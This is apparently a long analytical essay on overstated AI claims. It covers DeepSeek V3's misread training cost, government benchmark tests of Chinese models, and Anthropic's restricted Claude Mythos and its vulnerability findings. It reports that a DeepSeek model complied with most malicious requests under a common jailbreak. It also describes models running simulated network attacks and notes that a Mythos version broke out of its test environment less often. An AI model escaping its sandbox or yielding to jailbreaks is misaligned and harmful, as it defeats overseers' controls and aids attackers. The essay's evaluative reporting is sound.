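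According to the report, V3 was still cheap to train for its size because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to process any one token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which takes less computing and memory.

DeepSeek's cost claim was not an exaggeration, because its evidence supported it, but the wording was easy to misread. DeepSeek called the sum its "total training costs" and put "only" before the figure. It also announced that V3 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although V3 trailed both on factual questions in English and was slightly behind Claude in software engineering. The cost table states the assumed rental price but not that research was excluded, so anyone who copied the table left out the more important caveat.

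### How the figure became the price of catching up

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then among the best models of that kind. Many news reports gave the $5.6 million figure as R1's cost, although it did not include R1's training. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, again counting chip rental.

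Writers also compared the $5.6 million with American figures that might cover different costs. *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic review, compares it with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, which makes V3 look between 9 and 18 times cheaper. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) uses about $100 million for GPT-4o. Neither American figure is itemised like DeepSeek's. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so some of the difference comes from two years of improvements in chips and methods that everyone could use.

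The broadest comparison was between DeepSeek's $5.6 million and plans to build data centres. On 21 January President Donald Trump had announced Stargate, a project to invest up to $500 billion in them. That money was for several years of buildings and chips to train and run many models, whereas DeepSeek's figure covered two months of one model's training, but the comparison still seemed to discredit the whole American industry.

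The figure was still cited in 2026, after the excitement had passed. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments considering a model of their own, lists $5.576 million for V3 in a column headed "Cost (USD)". A ministry that budgeted from that line alone would cover the last stage of the project but not the research before it.

### The shock of late January

On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) describes DeepSeek as the first Chinese start-up to upend global stock markets.

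Investors feared that if companies could train leading models for a few million dollars, they would need far fewer Nvidia chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others argued that cheaper AI would increase total use. Nvidia's shares recovered, and in July 2025 the company became the first worth $4 trillion.

The misread cost figure cannot explain the whole fall, because the V3 report had been public for a month. R1 was new, free to download and nearly as good as a product OpenAI charged for, which was bad news for American companies whatever it had cost to make. The low figure probably made the news more alarming, since it suggested that DeepSeek's rivals had wasted money.

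Andreessen's comparison to Sputnik was apt in a way he may not have intended. Sputnik was a real achievement, but many Americans took it as proof of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist.

### Build faster, or sell China fewer chips

Some Americans concluded that their companies should move faster. Trump said on 27 January that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and said his company would bring some releases forward. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It also asked in that submission for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI had reasons to want both regardless of what V3 had cost. Soviet weapons makers had similarly used SDI to win approval for projects they already had.

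Others wanted tighter export controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that week that V3 was roughly what the existing trend predicted. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold each year. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions. If it cost $30 million, a similar model should have cost about $7.5 million a year later, close to DeepSeek's figure. On this reasoning, V3 was good engineering but no reason to think chips had stopped mattering.

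Amodei also expected companies to spend any savings on better models. Suppose one country has a million chips and another has 100,000. If a new method makes every chip four times as productive, the first country still has ten times as much computing power. DeepSeek had published its methods, so American companies could use them too.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, took a similar position at his confirmation hearing on 29 January, saying that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls and that this had to end. Opponents of the controls argued instead that a Chinese company had succeeded despite them. V3 is weak evidence for either view, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023.

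Neither the argument for speed nor the argument for controls required the $5.6 million to be DeepSeek's total spending. The first depended on how good the Chinese models were, and the second on how many chips China needed. Supporters of controls had a reason to correct the misreading, because DeepSeek's success was better evidence that chips mattered if the company had many expensive ones. Amodei's correction is right, but he runs a competitor that would benefit if Chinese companies had fewer chips.

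In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip, but in July it said it would allow the sales again. Trump's AI Action Plan, also published in July, called for faster building and directed a federal testing centre to evaluate Chinese models.

### What outsiders could verify about the cost

A rough calculation suggests that the final run was possible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, each chip would have had to average about 340 trillion operations per second, well below an H800's rated maximum.

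*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated the cost more carefully. From the model's size, the paper's formulas suggest a best training set of about 13.4 trillion tokens, near the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek reported, and about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10 percent below DeepSeek's count. The predicted cost is only $2.9 million because the paper assumes cheaper computing. DeepSeek's figure for the final run is therefore believable and, if anything, a little high.

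This check is only partly independent, since it starts from DeepSeek's own description of the model. It also cannot account for failed runs or earlier research. In the best-known outside estimate of DeepSeek's wider spending, the research firm SemiAnalysis put its total spending on chips as of January 2025 at well over $500 million, about 90 times the figure in the V3 report. The two figures do not conflict, because the V3 report prices the use of 2,048 chips for two months, while SemiAnalysis counted a whole stock of chips bought over several years. SemiAnalysis had no access to DeepSeek's accounts, so its estimate is much less certain than the arithmetic for the final run.

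### The American government's tests

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre named in the Action Plan, examined what DeepSeek's models could do and what they cost to use, but not what they had cost to train. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

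The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average to reach a similar level of performance, so DeepSeek, whose model was cheap in January, was not the cheapest to use by September. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models.

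CAISI tested a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models V4 Pro matched in DeepSeek's results.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
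| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% |
| Science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC) | 96% | 95% |
| Mathematics (SMT) | 96% | 94% |
| Translating programs (PortBench) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 46% |

On the first six benchmarks, V4 Pro scores slightly higher on average than Opus 4.6. On the last three, which DeepSeek's report did not feature, it averages about 16 points lower. DeepSeek may have chosen tests on which V4 Pro did well, or may have trained it on material resembling well-known public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about another Chinese model, says that many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. A more innocent explanation is that a gap between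 models hardly shows on a mathematics test where all of them score above 90 percent, but can still show on a test that most of them fail.

CAISI combined the results into one rating per model, on the kind of scale LMArena uses. V4 Pro got 800, Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1260. These ratings imply that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

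There was similar excitement before the next test. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A week later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model had "rocked the internet" by matching models like Opus 4.8. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model passed 42 percent of the hidden checks on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. Its overall performance was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then about six months old, though in cyber tasks it was similar to a model only four months old.

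### How far to trust a rival government

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls and promotes American technology. CAISI gains nothing when a Chinese model does well, and the department might gain when one does badly. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, announced the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His summary deserves little weight, because he would probably have said something similar about a much smaller gap.

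The tests deserve more trust than the announcement. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, so it could not drop the ones that favoured DeepSeek. It ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Both models are free to download, so a Chinese laboratory could rerun the public tests and expose an error.

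CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its 2025 finding on cost. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable freely downloadable model in the world. These findings are only partly against American interests, since officials who want money for AI might welcome a strong rival, but an agency that simply wanted to belittle Chinese models would have left them out.

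Two weaknesses remain. PortBench, which accounts for some of the largest differences, is secret, so companies cannot train on it, but outsiders cannot check whether it is fair either. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that they would not refuse tasks. That is reasonable when measuring what a model can do, but customers cannot normally buy that version.

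Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a benchmark of 41 flaws in browser software, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Because Britain is an American ally, its agreement corroborates the findings less strongly than a neutral state's would, but it has less to gain than the United States from a particular result.

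The testing centre has since become a less useful check. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), by November 2026 the centre had a new name, no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently become informally involved in overseeing it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any government-run project to build very advanced AI include a division to track adversaries' progress. That division would have the same conflict of interest, and outsiders would probably see even less of its work.

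### How large the gap is now

Most measurements in months put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

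Gaps measured in percentages are much less consistent. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, scoring 81.1 against 83.4. The gap had been 9 percent in May, according to *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) in The Business Times. Four days later *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, led with the same 3 percent figure. Yet only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

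Seven weeks after that, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 and 47 on another index from the firm Artificial Analysis, a gap of 28 percent. The firm had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. The article suggests that the lag could reach nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies had made it harder to copy their models' abilities by training on the models' outputs. The Bloomberg analyst had taken the October figures as a reason to doubt that export controls work. Companies take many months to turn chips into a model, so neither a month's benchmark scores nor a delayed release can settle whether the controls work.

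These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so the true gap could be larger or smaller, depending on what each country's laboratories hold back. The lag also depends on release dates. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but fell to ninth by mid-September as newer American models overtook it.

### Whether Western observers overestimate China

In 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans overrated Chinese language models, and that fear of China was a poor reason to avoid regulating AI. Several later episodes support them. The misread $5.6 million made DeepSeek's achievement look many times larger than it was. Two weeks after the praise for GLM-5.2, a test placed it well below the models it had supposedly matched. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank,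 published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" (summarised in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). He wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, but later measurements put the lag in or near that range.

There is also good evidence against them. According to DW, the German broadcaster, China had gone from as much as five years behind to a few months. If the lag stays at about seven months while American models improve quickly, Chinese models are improving just as quickly. Some of that improvement may come from copying, since in September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models, but copying would still make the Chinese models more capable.

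The panic of January 2025 is evidence that investors had underestimated Chinese companies. If they had been overrating them, they would not have wiped nearly $600 billion off Nvidia's value on discovering that one had a good model. They seem to have expected too little of DeepSeek before R1 and then, for a few weeks, underestimated how much its success had cost.

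## Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not put the model on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Like many exaggerations, this was an impressive claim about a system outsiders could not try, made by the company that gained most from being believed, but much of it turned out to be true. Anyone who dismisses every AI company's announcement as marketing can underestimate a company, as investors underestimated DeepSeek before January 2025.

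### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to crash a program, steal data or take control of a machine. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could fix their own code before similar models became common.

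Anthropic said in its announcement that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos generally available, but hoped to release similar models once it could block their most dangerous outputs. Many people summarized this as "too dangerous to release", though the announcement did not use those words.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) presents Anthropic's technical evidence. In one experiment, Mythos tried to write working attacks for flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. The paper also describes a few flaws that Mythos found itself, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

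The team withheld nearly everything else because over 99 percent of the flaws had no fix yet, and publishing them would have helped attackers. It admitted that withholding them made some of its claims "difficult to verify". To partly remedy this, it published hashes of some of the withheld reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing one character of the document changes the code. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had already written the text in April. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a similar check for the public ledger of findings that the company now keeps.

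The team promised to reveal each hashed report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw, which suggests that the reports exist. But a hash cannot show that a flaw is serious, or that thousands more exist. Anthropic estimated the total from a sample. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. The team wrote that if the remaining reports were as accurate, Mythos had found more than a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

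### Why withholding the model also blocked checking

Anthropic had a good safety argument for withholding Mythos. Once somebody finds a software flaw, attackers try to exploit it while maintainers write a fix and users install it. If Anthropic had sold Mythos in April, attackers and maintainers would have started using it at the same time. Anthropic instead gave maintainers a head start by letting them use it first.

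Withholding Mythos also removed the easiest way to check Anthropic's claims. Anyone could download Llama 4 Maverick and discover within days that it was not the model on the leaderboard, but only people Anthropic had chosen could run Mythos. A partner using free credits has little reason to complain in public, and a critic without access can argue only about what the company published. A company whose model was merely good could also have withheld it and benefited from the attention.

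By Spence's reasoning, withholding a model is a poor signal of its strength, because a company loses fewer sales by withholding a weak model than a strong one. Anthropic provided better evidence by giving Mythos to engineers at about 50 organisations, who would have noticed if it found nothing. One of those organisations was Google, which sells competing models.

### Reactions before the tests

In a New York Times column published on the day of the announcement, Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that if the tool became widely available, every criminal group and terrorist organisation could hack major infrastructure. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), published the same day, was calmer but also accepted the restriction.

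Anthropic said it had been discussing the model with American officials, and CyberScoop later reported that governments and financial institutions were reviewing the risks. JPMorganChase joined the project as a launch partner, and Google, a competing laboratory, also joined. By June OpenAI, another competitor, was running its own cyber-defence programme, Daybreak.

A sceptic could have reacted in much the same way, because a cheap precaution can be worth taking even if the claim behind it is probably false. A serious breach costs a bank many times as much as installing security updates faster, and faster updates also protect against human attackers.

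Anthropic also wrote that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", a conclusion that needed much more support. A warning about danger can thus become an argument for building faster, even when the company issuing it is holding back its own product.

### The critics' case

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates (how often the model reported a flaw that was not there) and had not let outsiders check. The rate matters because a tool could catch every flaw by flagging every line of code. The 198 reviewed reports did not establish this rate, since Anthropic reported how often the reviewers agreed on severity, and Mythos had already filtered its findings before anyone saw them.

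Marcus objected the next day in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that Anthropic had run its attack tests with sandboxing switched off (a sandbox confines a program after an attacker has taken it over), that free models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He was right about the sandboxing in the Firefox experiment, but Anthropic also reported a separate attack that did escape a browser's sandbox.

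In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed out that Anthropic had made a very similar announcement about Opus 4.6, which it said had found over 500 unknown flaws. Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a well-known security benchmark, and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent. Newport called this solid incremental progress. But the failure rate also fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent, so the scores alone do not show whether the improvement was large.

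The evidence about cheaper models came mostly from one experiment. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, extracted the faulty code and asked eight small models to assess it. All eight found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the harder OpenBSD flaw. Fort wrote that he had not shown that small models could find such flaws unaided. His company, AISLE, sells a security system that works with many models, so it benefits if customers think the choice of model matters little.

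After a reader's challenge, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. They still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. If a model wrongly flagged sound functions at that rate in a program with 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, its users would have to read about 1,300 reports for each real flaw, even if it caught all five. Repaired code may be unusually hard to judge, so the actual number is probably lower, but Khlaaf's question about false positives applies to these models as well.

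Later work partly supported Fort. AISLE's *System Over Model* reported that small models found the FreeBSD flaw while scanning code that nobody had narrowed down for them. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar independently repeated the test on about 50 files and found that two free models could detect the flaw, but raised so many false alarms that it was hard to pick out.

Newport presented the Fort experiment and a statement by the head of the AI company Hugging Face as separate findings, but the statement repeats Fort's summary almost word for word. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Marcus and the security researcher Bruce Schneier cited the same experiment. Several people repeating one result add little evidence for it, which was also a problem with the four anonymous officials in 1993.

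Newport concluded that readers should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone verifies them independently. That was reasonable advice in early April, but he had not followed it when he accepted a rival vendor's claim.

### What the outside tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute published its first results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, later in April. Testers built a simulated company network and directed the model to take it over, a 32-step attack that they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. Mythos got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

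The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed every attempt at a second simulation, of an industrial system.

The research non-profit METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In early May it published an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos. The estimate had a wide uncertainty interval, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. AISI calculated that the task length models can handle in METR's tests had been doubling every 4.2 months when Mythos was excluded and every 4 months when it was included.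 Mythos was therefore close to the existing trend on general software work, which gives the critics some support.

Mythos was further ahead on hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of the model completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend.

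Ten attempts per model are too few to tell whether one that succeeded six times is better than one that succeeded three times. If two equally good models succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37 percent of the time. The industrial simulation adds some evidence of a difference, since no other model had ever completed it.

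Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index in June. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some of the scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the index also included AISI's tests and new academic benchmarks.

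Epoch AI also explained why observers had disagreed about GPT-5.5. Some benchmark results came from an early version of Mythos, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a stronger version. Scores on several of the original benchmarks were also close to the maximum, so those benchmarks could not show a gap between two strong models.

Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI could not tell how much Mythos had improved at it. In May, reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had given its partners a great deal of free computing to search for flaws, and an older model with the same amount of computing might have found many of them.

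### How many of the flaws were real, and how many have fixes

Anthropic published its first detailed counts on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms working with Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) deserved a rating of high or critical.

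These counts make the claim of "thousands" believable. The reviewers had confirmed just over 1,000 serious flaws, with 4,450 of the model's high and critical ratings still to check. The total would pass 2,000 if they confirmed only one in four of the rest, and they have confirmed 62 percent of those checked so far. The rate for the rest may be lower, since Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the security company Echo warned the reviewed sample was unlikely to be random, but it would have to be much lower to make the claim false.

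The model's severity ratings were less reliable. In April Anthropic had reported 89 percent exact agreement with the ratings on 198 reports, but by May reviewers had rejected or downgraded more than a third of those they checked. Echo looked at the 27 flaws that had by then been listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and found that Mythos had rated eight of them critical, while outside scorers agreed on only one. Judging severity often requires knowing how people install and protect the software, which cannot be learned from the code alone.

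Maintainers are better judges of Anthropic's vulnerability reports than contractors, since Anthropic does not pay them to review the reports. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos scan of curl, a widely used data-transfer program that Stenberg maintains. The scan found one real flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Stenberg called the excitement "primarily marketing", according to bubbles.town. He had signed up for access but never received it, and someone else ran the scan for him. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it, so new flaws were very hard to find, and the result is a poor guide to how Mythos would perform on less closely examined software.

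In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" in how few fixes had followed, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. By 22 May maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explained that most of the usual 90-day period for fixing them had not yet passed, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

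Few more fixes had arrived by November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an audit by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed, and only 15 of those fixes had come since September. VulnCheck's researcher, Patrick Garrity, also found more than 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports, and questioned how Anthropic could claim that 94.2 percent of its findings were real.

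Garrity's argument has weaknesses too. A duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, which counts against Mythos's originality but not its accuracy. He credited 442 entries in the public catalogue to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, so the ledger probably understates how many flaws people have repaired. Few flaws have been fixed mainly because too few people are available to check and repair code. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

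Anthropic has since passed some of this checking to the maintainers, sending nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who asked for them. The results for curl were again poor. Stenberg rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Fewer than a quarter of the reports he had assessed were real, compared with 94.2 percent in the ledger.

Anthropic's partners reported much larger numbers. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic said in October that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. More than 33,000 of the flaws found by partners and by Anthropic were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partner figures came from 33 organisations and that over 9,300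 patches had followed. If these counts are right, the April claim was far too low. But outsiders cannot verify the total, because the partners checked their own software and reported to Anthropic. Anthropic's estimate that the true figure is at least five times higher is weaker still, because it extrapolates from a small group of partners that may not be typical.

### Which claims held up

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
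|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos found thousands of serious flaws | Reviewers confirmed 1,094 by May, with most still unchecked | Very probably true |
| Anthropic: some were in every major operating system and browser | Anthropic described examples from several systems and withheld the others in April | Partly confirmed |
| Anthropic: a leap in exploiting flaws | AISI's simulations, and Epoch AI's estimate of seven months ahead of trend | Confirmed, size uncertain |
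| Anthropic: a leap in finding flaws | Large increase in discoveries, but also in spending; little new in curl | Not established |
| Anthropic: its severity ratings were reliable | Reviewers upheld 62 percent of the high and critical ratings | Overstated |
| Khlaaf: no false-positive rate and no outside access | Anthropic published a rate in May; AISI had tested the model in April | Right about the announcement |
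| Marcus and Newport: cheaper models could do much of the same | True when someone supplied the relevant code; most also flagged repaired code | Half right |
| Marcus and Newport: ordinary progress | Near trend on METR's software tasks, ahead of it on hacking | Wrong about exploiting flaws |

Nobody can test whether a general release in April would have caused serious harm. The attack simulations had no defenders, so they do not show what criminals could have done to a well-run company. Critics noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe, but GPT-5.5 was weaker than the version of Mythos Anthropic gave its partners. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. The rest may have been of little use to them, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, which was the purpose of restricting the model.

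Anthropic's later conduct fits its stated reason better than it fits a publicity stunt. In May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic, after working with the American government, extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. By October security professionals could apply for a later version, Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic still vetted them and had not put it on general sale. Restricting sales for six months cost Anthropic more than a single alarming announcement would have, although it did not give up all the income, since partners would pay for the model once their free credits ran out.

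In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported, based on Anthropic's results, that the model was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment.

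## What a state gains and risks by claiming a lead in AI

Anthropic's competitors could respond to Claude Mythos by releasing a stronger model, and software makers could fix their code. A government that thinks a rival state is ahead in AI may respond more harshly, by deploying its own systems without enough testing or trying to sabotage the rival's data centres. A state that claims a lead therefore risks provoking such a response from a rival, even if the claim is false.

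### Showing strength or hiding it

Some military capabilities work only while the enemy does not know about them. A navy that can track enemy submarines loses much of its advantage once the enemy finds out and changes how it hides them. But a secret capability cannot deter anyone or win concessions in a negotiation. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* examines how states handle this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries. It concludes that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. Presumably, a state loses less by revealing a capability it can replace.

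AI could make some secrets easier to replace. A state that reveals a secret software flaw usually can't use it again, because the other side fixes the code. If the state has a model that can find many more flaws, it can reveal one to prove its capability and keep the rest secret. But the rival then learns that such a model is possible, which may help it build one. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the related risk that clandestine technology spreads.

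A state can also reveal a capability to make its rival waste money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Thomas Mahnken, who heads a Washington defence think tank, describes how a competitor that only partly understands a new weapon may spend heavily on defending against it. One of his case studies is the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army's interceptor tests of 1983 and 1984. The tactic does not require a false statement, because the rival fills in the missing details itself. But Soviet weapons makers used SDI partly to protect projects they already had, so the spending that such a disclosure seems to cause might have happened anyway.

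Sometimes a strong state prefers to look weak. In late November 1950, American officials estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, but more than 300,000 Chinese troops were already there. Slantchev (2008), in *Feigning Weakness*, presents this case as a puzzle, because China might have deterred the Americans from advancing if it had displayed its army openly. His 2010 article of the same name explains why a state might pass up that chance. During a crisis, a strong state wants its opponent to know its strength so that it gets a better deal, but if war follows, it wants to have been underestimated so that it can win by surprise. When surprise is valuable enough, the strong state may act weak even while it is still bargaining.

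A state that expects to use AI for cyberattacks in a war has the same reason to keep quiet, whereas a company selling a model rarely gains when customers underestimate it. Public claims therefore come disproportionately from those who want sales, funding or deterrence. An intelligence service that ranked countries by their public claims could miss the most dangerous one.

### The American military's AI strategy

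On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy for his department, formerly the Department of Defense. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) says that the American military must "build on its lead over our adversaries" and become an "AI-first" force. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and orders officials to make new commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of their public release. Seven projects, including AI agents that help plan campaigns, must produce a first demonstration within six months. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported Hegseth saying at the launch that the department was "pushing all of our chips in".

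One charge against the strategy is that it is "AI peacocking", a display of strength mainly for show. The wording partly supports this, since the document asserts a lead without comparing the American military with any other, and it names its projects "Swarm Forge" and "Ender's Foundry". But most of the document consists of orders, with deadlines and named officials, rather than claims about what systems can do. It also puts some projects in classified annexes, so the department is not advertising all of its work.

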